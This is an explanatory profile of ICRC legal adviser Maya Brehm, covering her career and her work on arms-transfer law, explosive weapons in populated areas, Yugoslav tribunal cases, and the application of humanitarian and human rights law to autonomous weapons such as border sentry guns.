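# Maya Brehm: career and work on weapons law, civilian protection and autonomous weapons

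## Training, posts and the legal background

Maya Brehm is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict. She specialises in weapons law, the rules on the weapons that states and armed groups may hold, sell and use, and how they may do so. Part of her work concerns autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. When she first spoke about them before governments, in May 2014, she had already worked for years on arms exports, cluster munitions, mortars and aircraft bombs. Many of the questions she raises about autonomous weapons are ones she had already raised about ordinary shells and bombs.

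### Degrees and posts

According to the author note in her *Protecting Civilians from the Effects of Explosive Weapons* (2012), Brehm took an MA in international relations at the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva and a master's (LLM) in the law of armed conflict at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. Her LLM thesis examined arms transfers from the standpoint of humanitarian and human rights law and won the Prix Henry Dunant for 2005.

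The same note confirms that Brehm was an ICRC protection delegate before she joined the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Protection delegates usually visit detainees, record what happens to civilians and raise abuses with the people responsible. The note gives no country or dates for this post. It also mentions several years with civil society organisations working on arms control, in Geneva and abroad.

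Her UNIDIR publications date from 2010 to 2012. She first researched the humanitarian impact of explosive weapons, particularly cluster munitions, and then led a project called "Norms on Explosive Weapons", for which she also ran the website and Twitter feed. UNIDIR dated the project's launch to August 2012, but August 2011 seems more likely. *Enhancing civilian protection from use of explosive weapons in populated areas* (Borrie and Brehm, 2011) already describes her as the project's manager, in a journal issue dated September 2011. That issue may have appeared late, but the project's main study, published in November 2012, is more than 160 pages long and is unlikely to have been written in three months.

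By then she was also writing with Article 36, a British NGO. *Unacceptable Risk* (Brehm, 2014) cites a paper on heavy weapons and civilian protection by Richard Moyes, Brehm and Thomas Nash, which Article 36 published on 9 August 2012. In May 2014 she spoke for the organisation at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, published *Unacceptable Risk* that November. The colophon names Brehm as the author, so she certainly did work for PAX, whatever the contractual arrangement.

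Brehm next worked at the Geneva Academy, where she had earlier taken her degree. According to the author note in her *The Human Cost of Bombing Cities* (2015), she was a researcher in weapons law there, lectured at the Centre for Education and Research in Humanitarian Action (CERAH), also in Geneva, and worked as a consultant in humanitarian disarmament. She continued her work on explosive weapons at the Academy, and *Explosive Weapon Effects*, a technical report from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), lists her in its expert group under that affiliation. She was still a researcher at the Academy in May 2017, when it published *Defending the Boundary*, her long briefing on autonomous weapons.

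In November 2019, Article 36 published Brehm's *Targeting people*, a policy note on autonomous weapons. She therefore worked for the NGO both before and after her Academy post, and may have continued during it, since she was consulting alongside her research in 2015.

Moyes is thanked in the acknowledgements of the 2011 article, the 2012 study, the PAX report and the 2017 briefing. He is a director of Article 36, which credits him with promoting the phrase "explosive weapons in populated areas" as a way to frame a humanitarian problem, and "meaningful human control" as an organising term in the debate on autonomy. Brehm's work shifted from explosive weapons to autonomy, as Article 36's was also doing.

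Brehm probably returned to the ICRC between November 2019 and the summer of 2021, but the exact date is uncertain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thanked her for peer reviewing a report on limits to autonomy in weapons (SIPRI 2020) and for commenting on another about autonomous weapons and the law of war (SIPRI 2021), both times without giving an affiliation. The earliest dated evidence of her return is from August 2021, when *Domestic accountability for international arms transfers* (Azarova, Isbister and Mazzoleni 2021) listed her as a reviewer from the ICRC. That paper covers court challenges to arms exports linked to the war in Yemen, a subject close to that of her thesis sixteen years earlier.

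Just Security, an online law and policy journal, lists Brehm in the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. According to her ICRC biography, she now works on landmines, cluster munitions and other conventional weapons. The biography includes autonomous weapons among her fields of expertise but does not identify her as the ICRC's current lead on the subject.

Three claims about Brehm's career appear only in a profile on the networking site me.sh and remain unconfirmed: that she was a consultant at the UN human rights office, that she held the title "Advisor and Geneva Representative" at Article 36, and that she co-founded ICAN Switzerland, the Swiss branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Her campaigning for ICAN Switzerland is better documented. In a December 2018 letter to supporters, ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn, credited Brehm and two colleagues, who all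 had full-time jobs elsewhere, with getting both chambers of the Swiss parliament to pass a motion for joining the nuclear ban treaty. A British peace group reposted the letter (Salisbury CND's *Swiss Parliament requested that the government join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018)).

### Whose views are they?

Brehm has written for institutions that credit authorship differently, which affects how much of a text readers can attribute to her.

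UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, funded by governments and foundations, that connects researchers with diplomats. Its authors express their own views, and the 2012 study, which Norway funded, has a disclaimer that its views are the sole responsibility of the author. Brehm used this freedom to conclude that preventing harm from the most destructive explosive weapons in towns might well require a move toward prohibition.

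The Geneva Academy teaches and researches the law of armed conflict and human rights, and it gives its authors similar freedom. Its disclaimer describes the 2017 briefing as "the work of the author". The Swiss foreign ministry funded the briefing, and Switzerland had its own position in the talks Brehm was analysing. In 2016 it had submitted a working paper for a "compliance-based" approach to autonomous weapons. There is little sign that the funding made her cautious about Swiss policy in general, since a year later she was lobbying parliament to overrule the same government on nuclear weapons.

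In the papers Brehm wrote for NGOs, the research and reasoning are hers, but the demands are the organisation's. Article 36 is a small advocacy group that wants stronger controls on weapons and more public scrutiny of them. Its funders have included the governments of Norway, Ireland and Austria and the AI company DeepMind, and it describes its work as independent of them. It published *Targeting people* under its own name and credited Brehm as author in a footnote. PAX named her as author in the colophon of *Unacceptable Risk* but declared that the views in it were solely PAX's responsibility. Even so, PAX's call for a clear boundary against certain explosive weapons in cities is close to what Brehm had concluded under her own name two years before.

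The ICRC gives a legal adviser the least room to express personal views. It deals with every side in a war, and states give weight to its legal positions because they are institutional. Staff do sign articles, and Brehm co-wrote one on landmines in 2025, but the main reports give the organisation's views. The January 2022 report on explosive weapons, for instance, is the ICRC's own even though a legal adviser drafted it. An ICRC position on autonomous weapons is therefore poor evidence of what Brehm thinks, even where it matches her earlier writing.

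### The law she works with

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies only in armed conflict. It limits how the parties fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. It permits soldiers to kill each other and allows for some civilian deaths, but limits both. Three of its rules come up throughout Brehm's work.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule also bans indiscriminate attacks, those that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

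Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Areas of harm* (2016), by PAX and Article 36, notes that some civilian harm is therefore legal. No formula fixes how much, and lawyers disagree about which kinds of harm to count. *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, an article from January 2017, describes a growing consensus that parties to a conflict must consider the foreseeable knock-on effects of explosive weapons in populated areas, such as a hospital failing because a strike cut its power.

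Precautions in attack are the practical duties for applying the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that they may lawfully attack a target. They must choose weapons, timing and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

If a mortar crew has orders to hit a command post beside a market, the rule of distinction allows it to target the post but not the market. The rule of proportionality requires the commander to weigh the shoppers who will probably die against what destroying the post would achieve. The rule of precautions may require the commander to wait until the market closes or use a more accurate weapon. Someone has to make each of these judgements for a particular place and time, so the rules are harder to apply when a machine picks the target.

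IHL also protects fighters who can no longer fight. Brehm explains in the 2019 note that attackers must spare anyone who is in enemy hands, defenceless because of wounds or sickness, or clearly trying to surrender, and that they may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

International human rights law (IHRL) covers what states owe to individuals in peace and in war, and it requires states to justify each killing. IHL allows a soldier in battle to shoot an enemy soldier for being an enemy soldier, but under IHRL a police officer may use lethal force only as a last resort, when it is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate to a legitimate aim. Proportionality in IHRL also limits the force used against the suspect, whereas the proportionality rule in IHL protects only civilians and their property.

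Brehm gives an example from Turkey in the 2015 article. Police had confronted presumed terrorists with firearms and explosives, probably hand grenades. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that lethal force might have been justified, but it found a violation of one man's right to life because the state could not show that the force was no more than absolutely necessary.

Human rights law still applies in war, but lawyers have not settled how it fits with international humanitarian law (IHL). The usual view is that whether a killing in combat was "arbitrary", and so breached the right to life, is judged under IHL. The choice of framework matters to victims because IHL, as Brehm points out, gives them no legal standing to enforce their rights, while human rights treaties can give them access to a court and oblige the state to investigate.

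Humanitarian disarmament is a political practice more than a body of law. Older arms control mostly aimed at a stable military balance between states. Since the end of the Cold War, aid organisations and campaigners have pushed to restrict weapons because of what they do to people. The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the best-known result. Brehm worked in this field as a consultant. In the 2015 article, she criticised its practitioners for not systematically using the language of human rights, though she saw signs of change in the debates on the arms trade, armed drones and autonomous weapons.

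Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Brehm describes the early steps in the 2017 briefing. The member states held informal expert meetings in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. France chaired the first and Germany the other two. In December 2016 the states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, with India as chair. The CCW discussions cover weapons only as means of warfare, so they exclude the use of the same machines by police or border guards. Brehm thought this was a serious gap.

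An autonomous weapon system (AWS), as Brehm uses the term, is a weapon that, once activated, detects, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS if its pilot chooses the target and fires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*, the Geneva Academy's web page for Brehm's project there, noted that by some definitions AWS did not yet exist. On the ICRC's broader understanding, they are in use now. The ICRC (2026) describes systems that attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It sees those limits loosening as swarms and AI-assisted targeting develop, and has called on states to urgently adopt new binding rules.

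## Arms transfers and explosive weapons in cities

### What a supplier owes

Brehm's journal article *The Arms Trade and States' Duty to Ensure Respect* (2007) examines what international humanitarian law requires of a government that supplies weapons for another party's war. Arms transfers were also the subject of her thesis. Lawyers had traditionally treated the legality of arms sales as a question of arms control law. In December 2006, the UN General Assembly had asked states whether a treaty on the arms trade was feasible.

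The key clause is in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, where states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules. On a narrow reading, a state only has to make its own forces obey the rules, while on a wider reading it must also do what it can to stop foreign governments and armed groups from breaking them. Under the wider reading, a state that sells shells to an army it expects to fire them at civilians breaches its own duty, even if its own soldiers take no part in the war. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, has rejected this reading.

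Under a separate rule, a state that knowingly helps another break international law shares responsibility for the breach. *Complicity and beyond* (2010) explores whether this rule is enough to make suppliers consider how buyers will use small arms. It is difficult to prove what the supplier knew. The duty to ensure respect demands more of suppliers because it requires them to prevent breaches.

Brehm also argued in 2007 that human rights law then contributed little to regulating the arms trade. In 2015 she wrote an article on how human rights law could be used to address bombing.

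States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Brehm returned to the subject in 2024, when she co-wrote *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law in Arms-Transfer Decisions* for Just Security. The article is an excerpt from an ICRC report on IHL and contemporary armed conflicts, so it gives the institution's view. It treats the wider reading of the duty as settled and sets out what suppliers must do to meet it. Before each transfer, the supplier must assess whether the recipient is likely to use the weapons to violate IHL. If the risk is clear or substantial, the supplier must refuse. It must also attach conditions or take other steps, before and after delivery, that can realistically offset the risk.

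The treaty instead forbids a transfer when there is an "overriding" risk of serious violations, which a government could read as permission to weigh the risk against the benefits of arming an ally. The ICRC holds that security, foreign policy and economic interests can never override the duty, and it finds it hard to see how weapons could serve peace where there is a clear risk of serious violations.

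The ICRC criticises three state practices:

- Some governments exempt whole classes of exports from the risk assessment, such as military aid, "defensive" weapons or sales to favoured partners. These exemptions appear to cover a large part of the world's arms trade.
- Some issue licences that last for many years with no periodic review, so a licence granted in peacetime can still be valid after the buyer has gone to war.
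- States that build weapons jointly sometimes agree to limit each other's right to object to a sale on humanitarian grounds. Others name the country of assembly as the "final destination" when they know that the finished weapon will go elsewhere. A state that makes only the guidance unit for a missile may then never assess the army that fires it.

Suppliers often respond to such concerns by asking the buyer for a written promise to obey the law. The ICRC sees some value in these assurances, including promises not to use heavy explosive weapons in populated areas. But a promise is only evidence of intent, so the supplier has to check it against the buyer's policies and record. If a clear risk remains, the sale must not go ahead. The supplier also has to monitor how the buyer uses the weapons and stop deliveries if a clear risk emerges later.

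### One category of weapon

At UNIDIR, Brehm moved from studying the sale of weapons to studying their use. In *Explosive Weapons* (2010), Brehm and Borrie proposed treating bombs, shells, rockets, grenades, mines and homemade devices as a single category. These weapons differ in design, but all contain high explosive and injure people and damage buildings mainly through blast and flying fragments. Unlike a rifle bullet, which hits one point, an explosion affects an area and can harm any soldier or civilian within it.

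Brehm and John Borrie credited the idea to *Explosive Violence*, a 2009 report by Richard Moyes, later of Article 36, for the British NGO Landmine Action. Moyes argued that governments already treat explosive weapons as a distinct category at home, since they generally keep them out of police work, almost certainly because of the danger to bystanders. In wars abroad, the same governments accept the use of these weapons among civilians to whom they may feel less accountable. He wanted users to justify such use publicly, starting from a presumption that it is unacceptable in populated areas.

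The second paper that year, *Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (Brehm and Borrie, 2010), defined an explosive weapon as a casing with a high-explosive filling, which is broad enough to include nuclear weapons. Brehm and Borrie also considered whether better technology would solve the problem of civilian harm. One manufacturer had advertised a missile accurate to within a metre as a way to reduce the danger to civilians in cities. Brehm and Borrie wanted evidence from real wars, because controlled tests leave out the conditions of combat and the vulnerability of the people nearby. They also warned that confidence in small, precise weapons could make commanders more willing to use them in towns, and so increase the harm.

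Brehm's 2012 study examined the international rules on explosives in transport and storage, arms control, terrorism, policing and war. She found them fragmentary and incoherent. Terms differed between fields, and few rules dealt specifically with blast and fragments.

Standards for ammunition depots set out how to identify and measure the risk to people living nearby. The rules on attacks in war contain no comparable agreement on how to assess the danger of an explosion to civilians, or on how much risk is acceptable. States decide both for themselves and seldom publish the details.

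IHL recognises that towns need special care. Brehm examined 26 texts on the conduct of war that both regulated weapons and protected civilians, and all but four referred in some way to populated areas. IHL also bans "area bombardment", which means treating several separate military targets in a town as if they were one large target. The ban grew out of the carpet bombing of the Second World War and later campaigns in South-East Asia. But it gives little protection when an attacker fires a very destructive weapon at a single target.

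IHL gives special protection to some places of worship but not to markets, although civilians made up 96% of the recorded casualties from explosive weapons in or near markets in 2011. Brehm thought this difference hard to justify.

### How a lawful attack can harm many civilians

Suppose an army finds an enemy ammunition store on the ground floor of an apartment block. The store is a military objective, so the army may attack it if the attack complies with the other rules. The families upstairs remain civilians, but the law treats their deaths as incidental if the army is aiming at the store.

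The commander then has to estimate how many civilians the attack will harm and compare that with the military advantage of destroying the ammunition. Civilian deaths and destroyed shells have no common unit of comparison, and harm can be extensive without being "excessive". If the store is important enough, a commander may conclude that twenty deaths are lawful, and another officer may disagree without either misreading the text.

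The test also applies to one attack at a time. If the army makes fifty such attacks and each kills four civilians, two hundred people die, but a lawyer assessing any one attack considers only four deaths. Damage to homes, clinics and water pipes builds up in the same way. Brehm noted that even the United States' detailed method for estimating civilian harm, which adjusts for the time of day and religious holidays, did not appear to include the longer-term effects of losing essential infrastructure.

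Finally, the legal test is what the commander could expect before the attack. An outsider who wants to challenge the decision needs to know what the commander knew, and armies rarely disclose it. Brehm and Borrie attribute part of the problem to missing data, because an army that does not record the harm from past attacks has little basis for predicting the harm from the next one.

### Three cases from the Yugoslav wars

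Brehm wrote *Unacceptable Risk* for PAX about three cases at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Criminal trials are one of the few places where armies' choices of weapon become public. She used judgments, transcripts and expert reports, and PAX interviewed three of the expert witnesses and received written answers from a fourth.

Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, was tried over the siege of the city between September 1992 and August 1994. On 5 February 1994 a single 120 mm mortar shell killed more than 60 people at the Markale market and injured over 140. A British mortar specialist called by the prosecution testified that a trained crew could hit within 40 metres of its target. Another British officer thought it illegitimate to fire mortars or artillery at a single building or vehicle in the city, because the shells would almost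 certainly hit the houses around it. The defence cited the same inaccuracy to argue that the civilian deaths were accidents.

The judges looked at the whole pattern of fire and found, by a majority, that Galić had conducted a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. They did not rule on mortars as a type of weapon. Galić received a life sentence on appeal.

Milan Martić, leader of the breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, had ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. They killed seven people and injured at least 214. The weapon was the Orkan, a launcher whose unguided rockets each scattered 288 bomblets.

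Gunners measure the spread of weapons such as the Orkan rocket in "probable errors". Half of all rounds land within one probable error on either side of the average point of impact, and practically all land within four. At a range of 40 kilometres, the Orkan's probable error was 173 metres sideways and 159 metres in range, according to a firing table. Practically all rockets fired from that distance would therefore land in a rectangle of about 1.4 by 1.3 kilometres, and their bomblets would spread further. The crews firing at Zagreb were 47 to 51 kilometres away. The judges held that the Orkan was an indiscriminate weapon that could not hit specific targets in Zagreb, so it did not matter whether the city contained any. Martić was sentenced to 35 years. Brehm cautioned that the court might have ruled differently on rockets with ordinary warheads or a shorter range.

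In the third, harder case, Croatian forces fired at least 900 shells and rockets into the town of Knin in August 1995, when at least 15,000 civilians were there. The trial judges had no complete list of the intended targets, so they inferred them from the craters. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of a known military target had probably been aimed at it. But at least 50 had landed 300 to 700 metres from such targets, which the judges considered too many to be errors. In 2011 they convicted Ante Gotovina, who commanded the offensive, and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police.

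Military experts on both sides thought 200 metres was too strict, and one from each side suggested 400. But the defence experts thought a wide spread was normal for this artillery and so did not show that the gunners had aimed at civilians. The prosecution experts thought it was a reason not to use the weapons in a town, at least without observers to correct the fire. One of them called it reckless or indiscriminate to aim the rockets at anything within 1,200 metres of civilians.

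In November 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard but split three to two on what followed. The majority set no other distance and found that, without one, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, so both men went free. One dissenting judge objected that this reasoning made it practically impossible to prove an indiscriminate attack from where shells land. The reasoning also perversely favours armies with less accurate guns, because they can explain away more of their misses.

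Brehm concluded that the law leaves ample room for disagreement about explosive weapons in towns. The split among the judges over Knin is better evidence of this than expert testimony, because the judges had the same record and represented neither side, whereas each side in a trial calls witnesses who help its case.

### What human rights law adds

In her 2015 article, Brehm argued that the debate on explosive weapons had neglected human rights courts, which judge states, whereas the tribunal tried individuals.

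Her main example is Russia's bombing of the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt in February 2000. Aircraft dropped heavy bombs with a damage radius of more than a kilometre, killing 46 civilians and wounding 53. Russia said it was protecting the villagers from armed fighters. The European Court of Human Rights found that using such bombs in a populated area, outside wartime and without first evacuating the residents, was incompatible with the care it expected of a law-enforcement body. The court did not have to decide whether the deaths were "excessive" compared with a military advantage. Some lawyers object to the court applying policing standards to what were in effect battles, a criticism Brehm acknowledged in her 2012 study.

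Human rights law also covers harm that is hard to account for when assessing a single attack. In 1998, a Colombian air force helicopter dropped a cluster munition on the village of Santo Domingo. The Inter-American Court found violations of the right to life and of the survivors' freedom of movement, because they had to flee. In a Turkish case, the European Court accepted that villagers had suffered inhuman treatment when they saw their relatives killed and had to collect the remains themselves.

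Such cases are hard to win. Two boys in Chechnya, Ali Udayev and Ramzan Yusupov, died in an explosion while walking home from school in October 2000. Their families blamed Russian troops, the government suggested that rebels were responsible, and the court found the families' evidence insufficient. Civilians can rarely identify a weapon from its fragments, and the army that fired it may hold the only records. Brehm therefore welcomed signs that courts were shifting the burden of proof. For instance, a court could presume that a state had dropped a bomb if it came from an aircraft, and could draw conclusions in the victims' favour if a government withheld information without good reason.

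This view of human rights law is more positive than hers in 2007, but it concerns a different question. Human rights law may offer little guidance on whether a state can sell a bomb and still give the bomb's victims a remedy against the state that drops it.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and defence witness in the Knin case, held that almost any weapon can be lawful or unlawful in a town, depending on the target, the alternatives and the danger to civilians. He acknowledged that US and NATO forces often restrict artillery in populated areas, but said this was a policy choice that the law does not require. On this view, the remedy for civilian deaths is better compliance with existing law, and a general limit would sometimes forbid a lawful and necessary attack.

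Brehm replied that armies can't be relied on to apply a rule consistently when they disagree about what it requires. According to Irsten's *UN First Committee Side Event*, when Brehm launched the PAX study at the UN in October 2014, she said the existing rules left much room for differing interpretations and that a clear standard would be welcome.

Brehm also drew a practical argument from the siege of Sarajevo. Bosnian Serb orders had restricted artillery fire into the city but let senior officers authorise exceptions. She judged the orders themselves, not the troops' compliance with them, woefully inadequate. In February 1994 the Bosnian Serbs agreed to move their heavy weapons 20 kilometres from the centre or place them under UN control. Shelling fell sharply, and by the summer people could walk the streets in relative safety.

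This is good evidence that a simple limit can work better than case-by-case discretion. But the Bosnian Serbs accepted the limit under threat of NATO airstrikes, and attacks increased again from mid-August. A clearer rule would help most with armies that want to obey the law but are unsure what it requires. It would do much less to restrain a commander like Galić, whom the tribunal convicted under the rules that already existed.

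States eventually chose something weaker than the boundary PAX had asked for. Talks on a political commitment began in Vienna in September 2015, and in November 2022 more than 80 states endorsed a Political Declaration in Dublin. They agreed to adopt policies that help avoid civilian harm, including by restricting or refraining from, "as appropriate", the use of explosive weapons in populated areas when they expect it to harm civilians. They also undertook to consider foreseeable indirect effects and to collect data where feasible. The declaration is voluntary and creates no new law. Russia, China and Israel did not endorse it in Dublin. Many governments and organisations worked on the declaration, and there is no public record of Brehm being credited with its text.

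By the time she turned to autonomous weapons, Brehm had spent several years studying harm across many attacks and asking those who use force to explain their actions. She was also starting to draw more on human rights law. In their 2010 paper, she and Borrie had already mentioned military robots in a footnote to their warning about technical promises. They called for the same evidence on robots as on any other weapon, namely public data on how they affect civilians in practice.

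## Human control and the limits of the law of war

### From future machines to present duties

Brehm made her first documented public statement on autonomous weapons on 14 May 2014, when she spoke for Article 36 at a lunchtime side event on technical matters. The event took place during the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which brought delegates from 87 countries to Geneva. The source is Article 36's account of the meeting, *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015), which gives the wrong year in its heading.

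Brehm presented Article 36's case for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The NGO had coined the term and put the idea to CCW delegates in a memorandum the previous November. It means that people must think about each attack and keep control of it. Carefully building a weapon and then letting it find its own targets would not be enough.

A practical reason for this framing was that every state that uses force has to decide what its commanders must know and do before an attack, and can decide that now. In a debate about technology, most delegates had little to say and a good excuse to wait, because only a few states may ever own the most advanced weapons and in 2014 nobody knew what those weapons would be able to do. Article 36 also held that the principles of humanity behind IHL and IHRL require people to reason morally about individual attacks, and it called for a new legal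 instrument to prohibit weapons and attacks that do not allow this.

Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control. The chair's draft report was less supportive, noting that some delegations wanted to study the concept further. Their request was reasonable, because the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much control is meaningful.

In *Defending the Boundary*, her 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy, Brehm wrote that the people who use an autonomous weapon system need the opportunity and capacity to assess whether they are obeying the law, and to take every step it requires of them. Legal duties bind people, and in her view a weapon only performs calculations, which are not legal judgements.

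Human control over a weapon does not have to be total. A landmine explodes with nobody watching, and the CCW's 1996 rules on mines allow this if the state records where the mines are, fences and marks the area, fits them with a mechanism that disables them, and eventually clears them. Many states later decided that such limits could not control the harm from anti-personnel mines, and banned them.

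### Which law governs a sentry gun?

The 2017 briefing focuses on armed sentry systems, which guard a border or the edge of a site. These are harder to argue against than a machine that seeks targets across an unlimited area. Few people defend such a machine, but supporters of AWS present sentries as defensive, limited and therefore acceptable.

The South Korean firm DoDaam makes one such sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, which stands in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It reportedly also guards airbases in the United Arab Emirates, a royal palace in Abu Dhabi, and airports, power plants and pipelines elsewhere. DoDaam advertises that the gun can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. The original version could fire by itself, but DoDaam changed it because of customers' concerns, and an operator now has to unlock the gun. The firm's engineers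 called the human role temporary. In 2017, Brehm knew of no deployed sentry gun that chose and attacked targets without a person directly involved.

Brehm's central claim is that international humanitarian law is never the only law that governs an autonomous weapon system, and in many cases is not the main one. Most people who approach a system guarding an airport or a pipeline, for example, are not soldiers. Most legal writers had asked whether a machine could tell fighters from civilians. Brehm asked the prior question of when the rules for fighting apply at all, and found three disputes that affect the answer.

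Human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory, so a state may not owe human rights duties to a person its weapon shoots abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has made exceptions, but not consistently. In the Banković case in 2001, it held that people hit by NATO air strikes were not within the jurisdiction of the states that carried them out. In 2007 it held that people killed by Turkish helicopter fire near the Iranian border were within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of their exact location. In 2014 it held that a death at a checkpoint in Iraq fell within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands, although Dutch soldiers did not man the checkpoint.

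The legal scholar Marko Milanovic doubted that states owe these duties to people targeted by drones. He read a British case from Iraq to mean that a state that only flies a drone overhead controls neither the ground nor the person. The United States denies that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights applies abroad at all. Brehm replied with an analogy to mass surveillance. Some lawyers argue that a state that spies on people abroad has enough "virtual control" over them to owe them human rights duties. If so, she argued, a state that watches people with a machine that can also kill them must owe those duties too. She added that states should not be able to escape their obligations by adopting a weapon that needs less human control.

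The analogy is weak as a statement of the law in 2017, because it starts from a proposal by scholars and Banković counts against it. Brehm called the point uncertain. Even if the analogy fails, customary law binds all states and sets nearly the same conditions for lethal force as the treaties do, so victims would mainly lose a court to complain to. The doubt hardly arises when a state shoots someone on its own side of the border.

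How wars begin is also disputed. Brehm adopts the view, shared by the ICRC, that a war between states starts when one state intentionally uses armed force against another. A mistake does not start one, nor does an agent who exceeds orders. If a border gun installed in peacetime detects a foreign patrol and opens fire, nobody has decided to attack the neighbouring country. Brehm therefore concludes that the gun has not started a war in the legal sense and that human rights law still governs the shooting. But she accepts that the neighbour may reasonably assume the attack was deliberate, and that the risk of escalation is real.

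Even during a war, the rules for fighting cover only acts designed to help one side by harming the other. If a state installs a gun to protect a power plant or a prison, Brehm would not presume that the gun's shots are part of the war. She also argues that soldiers have to follow policing standards where they control a situation well enough to arrest people. ICRC guidance from 2009 gives her some support, but most experts at an ICRC meeting in 2012 did not think control over an area was decisive. Many looked mainly to the target's status, function or conduct.

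Her answers to all three disputes favour human rights law, which may look too convenient. She treats the machine's fire as closely enough connected to the state to put its victims under the state's control, but not closely enough to show that the state wants a war. These positions are compatible, because a state that mines its own border has power over anyone who walks there, whether or not it intends to fight its neighbour.

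### Killing by category

IHL sometimes allows an army to kill people because they belong to a category, such as enemy combatants. Brehm calls this "categorical" targeting. Under IHRL, a state has to "individuate" force, justifying it by what the particular person is doing at the time. Even if a machine could reliably recognise the outward signs of a category, that would not show that this person threatens a life and that only lethal force will work.

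Her main historical example is the border that East Germany maintained between 1961 and 1989. Its guards used mines and fence-mounted devices that sprayed fragments when someone touched a trip-wire. The former head of the border troops later argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines were only in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and warning signs, and that people knew the danger. Brehm found his arguments strikingly similar to those for autonomous sentries.

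The European Court of Human Rights rejected such arguments in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), holding that the mines and automatic devices, together with orders to "annihilate" border violators, flagrantly infringed human rights. But East Germany was an extreme case because it prevented almost its whole population from leaving, so the ruling does not show that every automatic weapon on a border is illegal.

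In a case closer to what a modern government might try, Turkish forces had laid mines around their station, and a boy called Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The European Court did not dispute that the mines were there to protect the troops. Turkey had put up a fence and signs and had warned the villagers, but the court found these measures clearly insufficient, especially as the mines were on grazing land. Brehm infers that if a weapon reacts to anyone who enters an area, the state must keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill.

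Better sensors would not solve the problem. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the court still required the authorities to justify each use of lethal force, even when the person had ignored a warning, seemed to be armed or wore an enemy uniform. Police may shoot to save a life, often their own. Brehm argues that replacing the guards with a gun removes the danger to them and therefore a key reason for shooting.

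Suppose a state sets a border gun to fire at any human shape that crosses. The following three cases are not Brehm's, but her reasoning can be applied to each:

- **A migrant crosses in peacetime.** Human rights law governs the shooting. Stopping illegal entry does not justify killing someone who threatens nobody, so the state violates the right to life even if the gun works perfectly.
- **A smuggler crosses during a war.** The war does not turn an ordinary criminal into a fighter. If the gun is there to police the border, the guards need the same individual justification as in peacetime. If it is there to fight the enemy, it has attacked a civilian. The answer could change if the smuggler were supplying enemy troops, but the gun cannot tell that from a human shape.
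- **An enemy soldier crosses in an attack.** The defenders may kill the soldier for being an enemy soldier, without waiting for a threat to anyone in particular. They must stop if the soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

The gun may detect much the same warm, upright shape in all three cases. Supporters call the Korean demilitarised zone an ideal place for the gun because no civilians live there. "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy," a Samsung engineer said of a similar system. In June 2015 a North Korean soldier walked across the zone to defect, and a gun operating on that principle could have killed him.

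Some uses of force require individual judgement even in war. Brehm gives the example of an automatic gun around a prisoner-of-war camp. The Geneva Conventions treat shooting at escaping prisoners as an extreme measure and require a warning first, so a gun that fired at every escaper would be illegal. She also argues that weapons sold as "non-lethal" need no less human control, because stopping or detaining someone still interferes with that person's rights, and whether it is lawful depends on the circumstances. She leaves open one narrow use of automatic fire outside combat, in which police closely supervise a system that shoots a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second.

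### Choosing targets from data

A more advanced AWS might use data about how people in an area live, such as where they go and whom they meet, to infer who is dangerous. Brehm's first objection is that someone has to collect this data, and autonomous targeting would give states a further reason to do so. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2016 that even the fight against terrorism could not justify general and indiscriminate retention of people's traffic and location data.

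The software would then sort people by their resemblance to others. Brehm cites *Shimovolos v Russia* (2011), about a human rights activist whom the Russian authorities had listed in a database for finding "potential extremists". Police took measures against him because he was on the list. The European Court held that membership of a human rights organisation was not enough to justify an arrest. Police need stronger grounds to kill someone than to arrest them, so belonging to such a category certainly cannot justify a killing.

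The argument is weaker in battle, where membership of an enemy army can be a lawful reason to attack. But fitting a statistical profile does not make someone a member, and critics of US drone strikes had already objected that the patterns of behaviour used to select targets did not match the legal definition of a fighter.

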